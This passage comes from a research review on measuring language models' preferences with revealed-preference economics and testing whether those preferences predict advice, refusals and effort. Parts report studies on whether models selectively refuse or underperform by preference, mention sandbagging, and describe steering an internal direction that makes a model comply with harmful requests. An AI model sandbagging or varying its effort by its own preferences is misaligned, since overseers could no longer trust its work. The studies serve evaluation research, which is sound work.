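All four models were patient with balls but impatient with working scripts. The last column reflects more than framing, because a script that fails earns nothing and the model can also answer a problem directly. Untested code is a better comparison because it earns points by the same rule as the balls, and three of the four models still used their budgets early with it. However, the models were asked for correct code and weren't told that correctness wouldn't affect the score.

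These results show that an experiment with an imaginary budget can wrongly predict how a model spends a real one. They don't show that the models value anything differently when they write code, because committing early is a failure of planning. Both GPT models ran with reasoning turned off, so the gap might be smaller with reasoning on.

### Reasoning, personas, conversations and versions

Neither written reasoning nor larger size reliably makes a model's choices less sensitive to context. Sun and colleagues tested four Qwen 3 models with and without written reasoning. Reasoning didn't reduce the effect of the shopping cues, and it made two of the models more sensitive to them. The largest of three Gemma 3 models was about three times as sensitive as the smallest. In the country comparisons by Trhlik and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and Llama 3.1 8B the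 least. A possible explanation is that stronger models are better at inferring what a context implies about the user.

Mahajan and colleagues found that giving a model its own stated ranking of the 16 values before the dilemmas often made its choices agree less with that ranking. This happened with all the Claude models. A consistency score can miss the effect of a persona, as the experiments on sharing and risk showed.

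There is less evidence about long conversations. The closest comes from Sun and colleagues, who put eight example shopping problems before a question that had no cue of its own. The models chose the premium product 49 percent of the time when all eight examples had practical cues, and 74 percent of the time when all eight had pleasure cues. The examples contained no answers, so earlier text can affect a choice even without showing how to answer. But eight examples in one prompt are different from hours of conversation. A direct test would present the same budget at the start of a conversation, after 50 messages about something unrelated, and after 50 messages about vaccines.

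A new version of a model is better treated as a new subject than as a frame, because training may have changed its preferences. A company can update a model without changing its name, so experimenters should record the exact version and repeat a small set of budgets whenever the version changes. They also need repeats on the old version to tell an effect of the update from ordinary noise.

### What to do when the frame matters

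The simplest way to handle differences between frames is to average over them. This works well for order, labels and paraphrases, which carry no information about the outcomes, but badly when frames change how the model responds to prices. In the example, the elasticity of substitution is 1 under the original wording and 0 under the new one. Fitting a CES function to the average purchases gives an elasticity of 0.51, which doesn't describe the model under either wording. The average also depends on which wordings the experimenter included.

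Another response is to fit a separate utility function for each frame. If the choices pass GARP within each frame but fail when pooled, the model may have a stable ranking in each frame. If they also fail within frames, the change of frame isn't the only cause of the inconsistency. Separate functions are probably the best choice for predicting behaviour when the model will work in a few known contexts, such as a shopping assistant with a fixed prompt. However, they need more data and can't be used to predict choices in a context the experimenter hasn't tried.

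The third option is to keep only the rankings that hold in every frame. Bernheim and Rangel say that x is unambiguously chosen over y if y is never chosen when x is available. Suppose a dose is worth 1.5 seedlings under one wording and 3 under another. Under both wordings, the model prefers 10 doses to 10 seedlings, and 40 seedlings to 10 doses. The choice between 10 doses and 20 seedlings depends on the wording, so that pair stays unranked. The exchange rate becomes a range, from 1.5 to 3 seedlings per dose. Bernheim and Rangel similarly bound compensation between an amount that is never enough and a higher one that always is.

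Rankings of this kind can't form a cycle as long as the data include menus of three or more options, however inconsistent the choices are. If the data include only pairs, a cycle is possible. The rule also needs some adjustment for language models, because at temperatures above zero a model may occasionally pick almost anything. "Never" could become "less than 5 percent of the time in any frame".

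Each added frame can only remove rankings, so the result depends on which frames the experimenter allows. In an extreme example from Salant and Rubinstein, enough advertising can make a person choose any product, so no rankings remain. Bernheim and Rangel allow researchers to exclude some choices, but want them to state and justify their reasons. A good reason would be that the model miscalculates the prices under a particular wording.

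*Revealed-preference analysis with framing effects* takes a related approach for people, and recovers the preferences of those who choose consistently across frames. According to the paper, extending the results to everyone else requires knowing how preferences are related to sensitivity to the frame. The same caution applies to language models. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that the questions a model answers consistently are likely to be those where its preference is strong, so its answers to them may be a poor guide to its choices where its preference is weak.

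Finally, the experimenter can stop describing the model as a single agent. Trhlik and colleagues suggest treating its preferences as a family that depends on context. This seems premature when broad rankings hold across frames, as they did in the utility experiment by Trhlik and colleagues. It makes more sense when frames explain most of the variation and few rankings hold. In that case, the experimenter can still report how the model chooses under a particular prompt, but has no basis for calling the result the model's exchange rate between vaccines and trees.

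## Predicting choices at prices not yet tried

A utility function that fits a model's past choices may only summarise them. To find out whether it describes a stable preference, the experimenter has to use it to predict choices that were left out of the fitting.

With 100 dollars each time, the model bought 60 doses and 20 seedlings in budget 1, and 30 doses and 40 seedlings in budget 2. Suppose a dose and a seedling now cost 1 dollar each, and the model has 75 dollars.

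### What GARP alone predicts

In 1982 Varian showed how to make a prediction without choosing a formula for the utility function. His method keeps every bundle that the model could buy in the new round without violating GARP. For new prices p and a budget m, the prediction is the set

S(p, m) = {x : p·x = m, and x satisfies GARP together with the old choices}

If the model buys A doses in the new round, it buys 75 − A seedlings. The bundle from budget 2, (30, 40), would cost only 70 dollars at the new prices, so whatever the model buys is strictly revealed preferred to it. But at budget 2's prices, the new bundle would cost

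2A + (75 − A) = 75 + A

If A is 25 or less, the model could have afforded the new bundle in budget 2, so (30, 40) is revealed preferred to it. That would violate GARP, so the model has to buy more than 25 doses. The bundle from budget 1 adds no limit, because it would cost 80 dollars in the new round.

The prediction is therefore more than 25 doses and at most 75. Two thirds of random choosers would also fall in that range, so a correct prediction is weak evidence.

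Other test budgets give tighter or looser predictions. With 80 dollars at the same prices, the model could just afford the bundle from budget 1, which rules out buying more than 60 doses and leaves a range of 20 to 60, half of the budget line. With 60 dollars, the model could afford neither old bundle, and GARP would allow any choice. With 100 dollars, the only choice GARP would rule out is spending everything on one good. It makes sense to calculate these ranges first and run the budgets that rule out the most.

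Predictions for several new budgets must also be consistent with each other, and *Mutually Consistent Revealed Preference Demand Predictions* addresses this requirement. Suppose the experimenter adds a round with 78 dollars in which a seedling costs 1.10 dollars and a dose still costs 1 dollar. GARP allows the model to buy 60 doses in the 75-dollar round or 30 doses in the 78-dollar round, but not both, because in each round the model would be buying one bundle when the other was strictly cheaper. A single utility function avoids this problem because all its predictions come from one ranking of bundles.

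Varian's method gives no prediction if the old choices violate GARP. The experimenter can shrink the budgets as the CCEI does, but the prediction then weakens quickly. Keeping 95 percent of each budget lowers the minimum from 25 doses to 20. Keeping 90 percent removes the minimum, because (30, 40) costs 70 dollars and 90 percent of the new budget is 67.50.

### Tighter bounds from varying the budget

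Richard Blundell, Martin Browning and Ian Crawford narrowed Varian's bounds in two papers on household spending, published in 2003 and 2008. They used information about how purchases change with the budget when prices stay the same. For each set of old prices, their method finds the budget at which the buyer would choose a bundle that, at the new round's prices, costs exactly the new round's budget.

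Suppose further questions show that the model spends 60 percent of its money on doses at any budget size.

| Old prices | Budget | Bundle bought | Cost at the new prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget 1 | $93.75 | (56.25, 18.75) | $75 |
| Budget 2 | $107.14 | (32.14, 42.86) | $75 |

The model could afford both of these bundles in the new round, so whatever it buys is revealed preferred to both. If it bought more than 56.25 doses, its bundle would have been strictly cheaper than (56.25, 18.75) at budget 1's prices, which would violate GARP. Buying fewer than 32.14 doses would violate GARP in the same way, through the other bundle. The range therefore shrinks from 25–75 doses to about 32–56.

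Blundell and his coauthors had to estimate such bundles from surveys of British households that had different incomes but faced the same prices. An experimenter can ask a language model for them in a few extra conversations.

### Separating two functions that fit

Quite different preferences are possible even within the tighter range. The fitted function A^0.6 × B^0.4 predicts 45 doses and 30 seedlings. The function min(A + 2B, 2A + B) fits the first two choices equally well but predicts 37.5 of each, which at these prices matches the rule of always buying equal quantities. Both predictions are consistent with GARP, so the model's next choice is needed to distinguish between them.

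One answer may not be enough to tell which prediction is correct. If repeated answers have a standard deviation of 5 doses, a single answer would fall closer to the correct prediction about 77 percent of the time, and the average of seven answers would do so about 98 percent of the time.

More extreme prices separate the predictions further. Suppose a dose costs 4 dollars, a seedling costs 1, and the model has 100 dollars.

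| | Doses | Seedlings | Spent on doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A^0.6 × B^0.4 | 15 | 40 | $60 |
| min(A + 2B, 2A + B) | 0 | 100 | $0 |
| Equal quantities | 20 | 20 | $80 |

Both old bundles would cost more than 100 dollars here, so any choice is consistent with GARP. The predictions differ only because their formulas differ, so a test at these prices mainly tests the formula.

### Which choices to hold out

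With 25 budgets and ten answers to each, the experimenter can divide the budgets into five groups, fit the function to four groups and predict the answers in the fifth, then repeat until each group has been predicted once. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes this procedure, K-fold cross-validation, as an efficient use of limited data.

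All ten answers to a budget must stay in the same group. If they are divided between the fitting and test data, a table of the average answer to each budget will predict the test answers very well, even though it can't predict anything at a new price. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) does split individual answers at random and use such a table, but to estimate how accurately anyone could predict answers to the questions in the dataset.

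The experimenter should also report errors inside and outside the fitted price range separately. Liang describes a study of how people value lotteries in which flexible algorithms beat economic models when the fitting and test data came from the same domain. The algorithms did worse across domains, and the economic models did better than them where the test lotteries differed from the fitted ones.

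Holding out a wording is just as important for a language model. In the earlier example, rewording the prompt made the model buy equal quantities. A function fitted under the original wording would predict 45 doses in the new round, but the model would buy 37.5 under the new wording. To find the cause of such an error, the experimenter needs to test new prices under the old wording, old prices under a new wording, and new prices under a new wording. For consistency tests, Andrews suggests keeping the model's assigned role fixed within a batch of questions while varying the description of the same problem. This would work equally well here. Abels and colleagues go further in their work on decisions under uncertainty and hold out whole instruments.

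The experimenter should choose the error measure before seeing the held-out answers. The share of the budget spent on each good is usually a better target than the quantity bought. An error of $5 is 5 doses when a dose costs $1 but 50 doses when it costs 10 cents, so a measure based on quantities would depend mostly on the rounds with the cheapest goods.

When a model switches between two kinds of answer, squared error favours predicting their average, which the model may never buy. In that case it's better to score a predicted distribution of answers. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, changes the scoring rule according to whether a spread of parameters represents uncertainty about one agent or differences among many agents.

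### Simple rules and completeness

A prediction error means little without something to compare it with. Suppose the experimenter holds out three 100-dollar budgets, and repeated answers to each have a standard deviation of 5 dollars. The table shows average spending on doses and three predictions of it.

| | Actual average | Equal split | Constant share | CES function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out budget 1 | $65 | $50 | $60 | $64 |
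| Held-out budget 2 | $60 | $50 | $60 | $60 |
| Held-out budget 3 | $55 | $50 | $60 | $56 |
| Mean squared error | 25.0 | 141.7 | 41.7 | 25.7 |

Choosing at random would give an error of 975, so all three predictions look excellent by that standard. Even predicting the exact average every time would give an error of 25, because the answers vary between conversations.

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, combine these figures into one measure:

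completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − irreducible error)

Here "model" means the theory making the prediction. The naive error is the error of a simple rule, and the irreducible error is the lowest that any prediction from the measured information could achieve. With an equal split as the naive rule, the naive error is 141.7. The CES function's error is 25.7 and the irreducible error is 25, so the function is (141.7 − 25.7) / (141.7 − 25) ≈ 99 percent complete.

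But the constant-share rule ignores prices and is still 86 percent complete by the same measure, so most of the CES function's score comes from knowing that the model spends about 60 dollars on doses. With the constant-share rule as the naive rule, the CES function is still 96 percent complete, which is much better evidence that it captures the model's response to prices.

The function fitted to the first two choices in the running example cannot pass this stricter comparison, because maximising A^0.6 × B^0.4 is itself a constant-share rule. For GPT-3.5, the experimenter should also include a rule that divides points in proportion to the options' returns. That rule has no parameters to fit, so a utility function that predicts no better than it does adds little.

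Fudenberg and colleagues show why raw error can mislead. They tested how well cumulative prospect theory, in which people misjudge probabilities and treat losses differently from gains, predicts the sure amounts that people consider as good as a lottery. The theory was 92 percent complete, even though its mean squared error of 68.43 seems high. Most of that error was noise that no theory using the same information could have predicted. A theory of how people perceive randomness was only 14 percent complete, so it had much more room for improvement.

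Completeness also depends on what the experimenter measures. In the earlier breakdown of spending by price and wording, price accounted for a variance of 69.4, and wording and its interaction with price accounted for another 94.4. A theory that perfectly predicted the average effect of price would be 100 percent complete if the experimenter recorded only prices, but 42 percent complete if the experimenter also recorded the wording. A theory that scores high on data from a single prompt may therefore score much lower when the wording varies.

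The irreducible error is easier to estimate with language models than with people, because the experimenter can repeat each budget many times in new conversations. At a temperature of zero, the answers may barely vary. The irreducible error will then be close to zero, and every small quirk in how the model rounds its answers will count as an error in the utility function's predictions.

### Predictions that could have failed

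A theory can also be complete because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. Liang describes how to measure a theory's restrictiveness by fitting it to randomly generated behaviour and comparing its error with that of a simple baseline. A score of 0 means the theory can fit any pattern, and a score of 1 means it does no better than the baseline. A popular version of prospect theory scored only 0.28 on lotteries with two outcomes, so its success there is weaker evidence than its completeness suggests.

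Extra parameters may add little. *Could It Have Fit Anything?* (2026) found that a two-parameter version of cumulative prospect theory was nearly as complete as the full version and ruled out much more behaviour. The paper also used language models to predict people's valuations, and warns that those models may have seen the public data in training. Experiments on the models' own choices could have a similar problem if the budgets come from a published study, which is a good reason to generate new prices.

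Einsiedler uses a stricter test that takes parameters from earlier literature instead of fitting them to the new data. Under this test, expected utility theory kept most of its completeness, prospect theory kept two thirds, and a theory based on disappointment kept none. An experimenter could similarly fit a function to one version of a language model and use that function, unchanged, to predict the next version's choices.

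### What worked for people

Keaton Ellis, Shachar Kariv and Erkut Ozbay ran the most relevant comparison of economic and machine learning models on people's choices. They had nearly 1,000 subjects choose bundles from budget sets, where each good paid out in a different state of the world, and predicted each person's choices separately. *Microeconomic Model Analyses* (Ellis, 2023) reports that a standard economic model outperformed every machine learning model they tried. Its lead was larger for people whose choices were closer to a consistent ranking.

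In a follow-up, moving from two goods to three barely reduced the models' completeness but made them much more restrictive. Economic models with a single parameter for attitude to risk were enough to capture individual behaviour. This result is encouraging for experiments with more than two outcomes, but all the choices were about money, and a single parameter may not describe trade-offs between unrelated goods.

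Economic models may have had an advantage because one person makes relatively few choices, which leaves little data for training a flexible algorithm. An experimenter can collect thousands of choices from a language model, so flexible algorithms could well do better on that data, at least within the fitted price range. If one of them predicted choices on held-out budgets much more accurately than the CES function, the language model's choices would contain some regularity that the function misses.

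### Teaching a forecasting model about GARP

Revealed preference can also improve predictions without a fitted utility function. Aguiar and Kashaev took Chronos-2, an Amazon model that forecasts sequences of numbers, and trained it further on 40,000 artificial consumers, each with 50 rounds of purchases that satisfied GARP. A program created each consumer by drawing a random bundle for each round and keeping it only if it didn't contradict the earlier ones.

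They then tested the model on the 154 people from the earlier experiment with three goods and 50 budgets. They gave it each person's first 35 choices and the prices in the later rounds, and it predicted what the person bought in those rounds. The table shows the average distance between the predicted and actual bundles.

| Rounds predicted | Random affordable bundle | Original Chronos-2 | Trained on GARP data |
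|---|---|---|---|
| Next 1 | 31.48 | 20.53 | 14.09 |
| Next 5 | 29.98 | 16.97 | 14.04 |
| Next 10 | 29.75 | 16.83 | 13.92 |
| Next 15 | 29.95 | 17.29 | 14.23 |

The extra training reduced prediction error by 31 percent for the next round and by 17–18 percent over longer periods. Over ten rounds, predictions improved for 121 of the 154 people, even though most of them violated GARP. More consistent people were easier to predict, but the correlation between CCEI and accuracy was only 0.456, so a high CCEI doesn't guarantee accurate predictions.

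These results show that examples of consistent behaviour can help predict the choices of people who are only roughly consistent, but not how much of the improvement came from GARP itself. The artificial consumers always spent their whole budget, so Chronos-2 may have improved partly by learning how prices limit quantities. Training it on artificial consumers who spend everything but choose at random would separate the two effects. Aguiar and Kashaev also didn't compare their forecasts with a fitted utility function or a constant-share rule.

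People made the choices in this experiment, and Chronos-2 only forecast them, so the results are not direct evidence of whether a language model's own purchases are predictable.

### The missing test on language models

The closest evidence on language models comes from hotel bookings. Kireyev used utilities fitted to choices between two hotels to predict choices among five hotels, in 300 new tasks with newly drawn prices. Five language models each chose the hotel with the highest fitted utility 42–52 percent of the time, against 20 percent by chance, and one of the top two hotels 66–84 percent of the time, against 40 percent by chance.

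So the fitted utilities predicted choices from longer lists better than chance, even for Llama 3.1 8B, which still picked the first hotel 61 percent of the time. But chance is a weak baseline, since always predicting the cheapest or best-reviewed hotel might have done nearly as well for some models. The models also chose among listed options, as in other studies that have predicted held-out pairwise choices, and never had to decide how much of each good to buy.

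No published study appears to have fitted a utility function to a language model's budget choices and then predicted how much of each good the model would buy at held-out prices. Andrews discusses the main budget experiments on language models in a paper updated in August 2026 and mentions no such test.

The data Chen and colleagues collected from GPT-3.5 would allow a first attempt at predicting choices at untried prices. A function fitted to 20 of the 25 rounds would probably predict the other five well, because the model's answers were regular. It would probably fail when the prompt restated the prices, because the model's choices were then much less consistent.

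A better test would use a current model and 30 budgets for doses and seedlings. The experimenter would fit the function to 20 budgets and hold out ten, five inside the fitted price range and five outside it. Each budget would appear in three wordings, one of them also held out, with ten new conversations for each combination, or 900 short conversations in total. The experimenter would then check whether the function beats both constant shares and the proportional rule on the held-out budgets under the held-out wording.

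## Predicting advice, refusals and quality of work

A utility function may predict how a model divides new budgets but not how it advises a user or writes an essay. A transfer test checks whether elicited utilities predict behaviour in a different kind of task.

### Designing a transfer test

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether the model in the running example works harder for outcomes it prefers. The fitted function, x^0.6 × y^0.4, gives 90 doses and 10 seedlings a utility of about 37, and 10 doses and 90 seedlings a utility of about 24. Neither bundle has more of both goods, so the prediction about which one the model will work harder for depends on the fitted trade-off. The experimenter asks for the same essay in two prompts, and in each tells the model that a sponsor will fund a different one of these bundles if the essay wins a competition.

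The essays should come from new conversations, so that the model can't match them to its earlier budget answers. Only the bundle should differ between the two prompts. If one essay were about vaccines and the other about trees, the comparison would mix the model's preferences with its knowledge of the two subjects.

The test also needs a positive control, such as an instruction to try as hard as possible, which should improve the essays if anything can. If the instruction doesn't improve them, the model may already be doing its best, or the scoring may be too crude to detect an improvement. In either case, finding no difference between the bundles would mean little. The judges shouldn't know which bundle was at stake, and they should see each pair of essays in both orders.

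The number of essays needed depends on the smallest effect the test should detect. If the essay for the preferred bundle has a true win rate of 60 percent, about 190 pairs give an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 percent significance level. A true rate of 55 percent requires about 780 pairs, and 51 percent requires nearly 20,000. These figures exclude pairs that the judges call a tie.

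### Advice on where to donate

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, compared the preferences of five models from two companies with the models' behaviour in separate conversations. The models ranked 72 entities that users in the experiment wanted to donate to. The researchers don't name the models or the entities.

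Each model compared all 2,556 pairs of entities five times. Slama and colleagues turned the results into Elo ratings, a scoring system from chess. In their version, every entity starts at 1,500 and the ratings update only once, so a rating is the number of wins on another scale. The resulting order correlated at 0.91 to 0.92 with the order the models gave when they ranked 36 of the entities directly.

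The table shows how each model's ranking correlated with its behaviour. A positive number means the model was more favourable to the entities it preferred.

| Correlation with the ranking | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on which of two to fund | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Division of $100,000 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Fewer refusals to give advice | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
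| Accuracy on reading questions | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.64 | −0.24 | −0.10 |
| Fewer refusals on reading questions | never refused | never refused | 0.69 | −0.54 | 0.23 |

For the first row, a simulated user who had won 1,000 dollars asked each model which of two entities to give the money to. All five models recommended the entities they had ranked highly.

This is less surprising given that the ranking prompt was about which entity has the most positive impact on the world. A model that rates one entity as more useful would naturally recommend it, even if the model had no preference about where the money went. The result shows that the models' judgments carry over to new conversations, which matters to anyone who takes their advice. It is much weaker evidence that the models prefer these entities to get money.

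Dividing 100,000 dollars among the entities is a budget choice at fixed prices, since giving any entity a dollar costs the user a dollar. With only one set of prices, the answers can't violate GARP, and they can't show how a model would respond if one entity could do twice as much with each dollar. The prompt also called for different amounts, with more money for "more useful" entities, so some of the correlation came from models following instructions.

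### Refusals to give advice

Models often refused the donation questions. To get enough advice to analyse, Slama and colleagues used prompts that made each model begin its reply by agreeing to answer. They then repeated the test without these prompts, asking each question up to 100 times until the model gave a valid answer. All five models needed more attempts for entities they had ranked low. When both entities in a pair ranked low, refusals increased by more than expected from the two separate effects.

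The reasons given in refusals also varied with the entity's ranking. For models C, D and E, 51 to 61 percent of refusals about the lowest-ranked quarter of entities called the donation a personal decision, compared with 96 to 99 percent for the highest-ranked quarter. The share citing neutrality fell from 27–30 percent to 1–2 percent.

One possible explanation is that the low-ranked entities were more controversial. Developers often train models to stay neutral on controversial subjects, and controversy could also lower an entity's ranking. The ranking would then predict refusals without causing them. To test this, an experimenter could ask people to rate how controversial each entity is and check whether the ranking still predicts refusals among entities rated equally controversial.

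### Reading questions and longer tasks

In the next test, a user asked for help with a yes-or-no question about a short passage and promised to donate the $1,000 prize to a named entity. The entity had no bearing on the correct answer, but two models were more accurate when the money would go to an entity they preferred.

The differences were tiny. Model C's accuracy rose from 88.9 percent for the least preferred entities to 89.5 percent for the most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. The correlation of 0.64 between accuracy and ranking means that accuracy rose fairly regularly, even though the increase was small. Averaging over thousands of questions makes even very small differences visible.

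Model D showed a negative correlation instead, which missed the planned significance threshold on the main set of questions but met it on a second set of 3,270. Model D also refused reading questions more often when the prize would go to an entity it preferred, although it had refused donation advice less often for those entities. The same model's preference ranking can therefore correlate with refusals in opposite directions on different tasks.

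Slama and colleagues then tested models on longer tasks, in which they could search the web and run programs. The tasks were 53 general research questions and 16 hacking challenges, and the researchers promised donations to each model's five most preferred or five least preferred entities. They found no significant difference in success for any model.

These tests could have missed small effects. If we treat every run as independent and assume a success rate of 50 percent, the research questions had an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of about 5 percentage points, and the hacking challenges a gap of about 10. They would almost certainly have missed an effect as small as Model C's. The longer tasks also had no positive control, so it's unclear whether any change to the prompt would have improved the models' performance.

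Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may outweigh the models' preferences among entities. They kept the models' written reasoning to a minimum, so the results describe fairly automatic responses. According to the institute's summary of the work, they didn't directly measure sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

### Offering preferred outcomes for good work

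Zhou and Ackerman ran a transfer test much closer to the essay competition above. They first fitted Thurstonian utilities to seven models' pairwise choices among outcomes in four groups: saving people of different religions, saving people from different countries, saving animals, and enacting policies. The utilities predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9 percent for every model and group.

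The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompts came in pairs, with a promised outcome from the top third of that model's ranking in one prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models judged the texts without seeing the promised outcomes.

The researchers chose writing tasks because their strongest appeal for effort had not improved scores on three standard tests of science, maths and coding. Those tests would have failed the positive control. The table shows how often the first version in each comparison won, excluding ties.

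| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Preferred outcome against a children's hospital project | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
| Call for maximum effort against no such call | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

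Offering preferred outcomes made almost no difference to the models' writing, while asking for more effort made a large one. Asking for effort significantly improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, and offering preferred outcomes did so in none. Asking for effort also changed the texts in other ways, for example by making reports on technical failures about 66 words longer, while offering a preferred outcome added fewer than 2 words.

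The average result is strong evidence against a large effect. The judges rated one text better in 3,865 of the 8,400 pairs and called the rest ties, so the slight advantage for preferred outcomes came from fewer than half the pairs. The results for individual models are less conclusive. Each combination of model and task had on average about 138 pairs that were not ties. The preferred outcome had to win about 64 percent of these to be significant after correction for 28 tests, so a smaller effect in one model could have gone undetected.

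Zhou and Ackerman also checked whether the outcomes differed too little in utility to produce an effect. Larger gaps didn't reliably produce higher win rates, although the 10 percent of pairs with the largest gaps had the highest rate, 57.3 percent. Ackerman has since traced that figure to the policy outcomes, where models seemed to write worse for policies they disliked rather than better for those they liked. Letting the models reason before writing didn't produce an effect either.

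### Harmful outcomes and readers' objections

For the harmful comparison, Zhou and Ackerman picked outcomes that training had probably taught models to avoid, such as funding research on biological weapons. Some models refused, and the analysis excluded those refusals. The remaining texts were worse on average than texts written with no stated outcome. The gap was largest for grant summaries, where summaries written with a harmful stated outcome won only 29.9 percent of decided comparisons.

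These results show that models can respond to the consequences described in a competition prompt. But the harmful outcomes were the same for every model and didn't come from the fitted rankings. The poorer writing may be a milder form of trained refusal rather than a response to low utility.

One reader suggested that the models could tell the competition was invented. Ackerman replied that harmful outcomes in the same prompts had changed the writing, and that the models' written reasoning rarely showed suspicion. The second point is stronger, because a model might react to any mention of biological weapons even if it doesn't believe the prompt. Another reader asked whether the models were already writing as well as they could. The call for effort improved texts that already had a good cause attached, which is good evidence that they were not.

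Ackerman acknowledged that the study was limited to models that had already been trained to act as assistants rather than just predict text. That training rewards good work on every request, so it might have removed an earlier link between preference and effort.

In *Value Leakage*, by contrast, models' persistence at a task depended on who would receive a donation. Both results could hold, because persistence and quality are different measures. A model could stop earlier when the donation goes to a cause it dislikes, yet write equally good text until then.

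### Choosing which task to do

A reader also pointed Ackerman to a study that seemed to contradict his. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, asked five models to rate how motivated they were to do each of 1,305 tasks. In separate conversations, each model saw 1,500 pairs of tasks and was told to choose one task from each pair and do it, but the experimenters stopped the model once it had chosen.

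The ratings predicted choices, but not very precisely. When a model picked the same task both times it saw a pair, it had rated that task 12 points higher than the other on average. The chosen task had the higher rating in only about 58 percent of pairs, though ties may have lowered this figure. The tasks also appeared in the same order both times, so a model that favoured whichever task came first would have seemed to have a clear preference between them.

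The ratings correlated with the quality of the models' work at 0.33 to 0.41. This comparison is across different tasks, some much harder than others. The list included counting to a billion, physical actions, and requests that a model should refuse. A low rating may only mean that the model expects to do badly. Ackerman made a similar point in reply to the reader, noting that his own experiment kept the task fixed and changed only the outcome.

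Nahum and colleagues also tested the effect of adding a sentence before a task without changing the task itself. When the sentence promised a 1,000-dollar reward for one of two tasks, the models chose that task 81 percent of the time on average. When it called a task too difficult and effort pointless, they chose that task only 12.5 percent of the time. Discouraging sentences also made the work worse, while encouraging ones had mixed effects, and the promised reward did not reliably improve the work. These results fit Zhou and Ackerman's fairly well, because a discouraging sentence such as "there is no point in trying hard" is close to an instruction.

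Prices can show how strongly a model prefers a task. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Valen Tagliabue and Leonard Dung asked three Claude models what they would like to talk about. They then let each model explore four virtual rooms, each containing 20 letters to answer. One room matched the topics the model had named. The other three contained coding problems, repetitive tasks, and criticism of the model.

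In one version, after the model had read four letters, it received 200 coins and had to pay to enter rooms. The preferred room cost 20 coins and the criticism room 2. In another version, the model earned 2 coins for entering the preferred room and 20 for entering the criticism room. The table shows the share of letters that each model read in the preferred room.

| | No coins | Preferred room costs most | Preferred room pays least |
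|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | 19% |

Without coins, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 clearly favoured the topics they had named. In the other versions, the preferred room cost ten times as much as the criticism room or paid a tenth as much, so Tagliabue and Dung argue that shares near 25 percent still show a strong preference.

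That argument is weaker than it looks, because the budget rarely constrained the models. On average, they finished with between 130 and 173 of their 200 coins, which had no other use, so a model could have visited its preferred room more often without giving anything up. Models also paid for each entry to a room rather than for each letter. A model that paid 20 coins and read ten letters spent 2 coins per letter, the same as a model that paid 2 coins to enter the criticism room and read one.

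The shares also include the first four letters, which the models read before any prices applied. Sonnet 4 read only about ten letters per session in the version with rewards, so those four could have greatly affected its share. The averages are also imprecise because each version had only ten sessions. Opus 4's share in the version with rewards ranged from 7 to 58 percent.

A better version would charge for each letter, give the model too few coins to read everything it wanted, and vary the prices across sessions. The experimenter could then test whether the choices satisfy GARP and estimate how many coding problems a model would give up for one letter on its preferred topic.

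### Changing the preference directly

The experiments so far all changed the prompt and observed the response. With open models, researchers can also change the internal activity that seems to represent a preference. They can find that activity with the readout from *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, which predicted the utilities of tasks it wasn't trained on, with correlations of 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B. The correlations fell only to 0.83 and 0.87 on topics left out of its training.

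The readout corresponds to a direction in Gemma's internal activity. The researchers pushed the activity along this direction while Gemma processed the first of two tasks, and in the opposite direction while it processed the second. By varying the strength and sign of the push, they moved the probability of choosing the first task from about 1 percent to about 99 percent. Pushing in a random direction had no effect.

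An earlier report on the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, found a much weaker effect. The push changed choices by about 17 percentage points, and only for pairs where the model had no firm preference. The later experiment applied the push at an earlier stage of the model's processing, which may explain much of the difference.

This is the best evidence that something the fitted utilities track helps cause choices, at least in Gemma. Pushing along the direction could also make the model comply with harmful requests that it would normally refuse, so task choices and refusals seem to share part of a mechanism.

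It's less clear that the direction represents liking a task. The same readout also separates true statements from false ones, so it may track something broader, such as whether a response would be good or acceptable in the current context. An experimenter could combine this method with Zhou and Ackerman's competition by pushing along the direction while the model processes the promised outcome. If that improved the model's essays, preferred outcomes probably had no effect before because the model represents their value only weakly in that prompt.

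### Why the three tests can disagree

Advice is the easiest behaviour to predict from a ranking, because the user asks the model to compare the same outcomes again. The prediction requires only that the model's judgements about which outcome is better are stable. A choice between tasks also compares two options directly, but it can reflect the tasks' difficulty, safety training or the model's prediction of what the user wants.

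Working harder for an outcome requires more. The prompt mentions only one outcome and doesn't ask the model to evaluate it. The model has to work out how valuable the outcome is, recognise that better work makes it more likely, and adjust its effort. An economist would describe this as choosing effort e to maximise

q(e) × V − c(e)

Here q(e) is the probability of winning, V is how much better the outcome is than nothing happening, and c(e) is the disutility of effort. Suppose effort e ranges from 0 to 1, q(e) = e and c(e) = 2e². The best level of effort is then V/4, so doubling the value of an outcome from 1 to 2 doubles effort from 0.25 to 0.5.

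But if effort doesn't reduce the model's utility, the model should do its best for any outcome with a positive V and its worst for any with a negative V, regardless of V's size. In three of Zhou and Ackerman's four groups, every outcome saved at least one person or animal, so such a model could strongly prefer some of them to others and still write equally well for all of them. It would also write worse for harmful outcomes, as the models in the study did.

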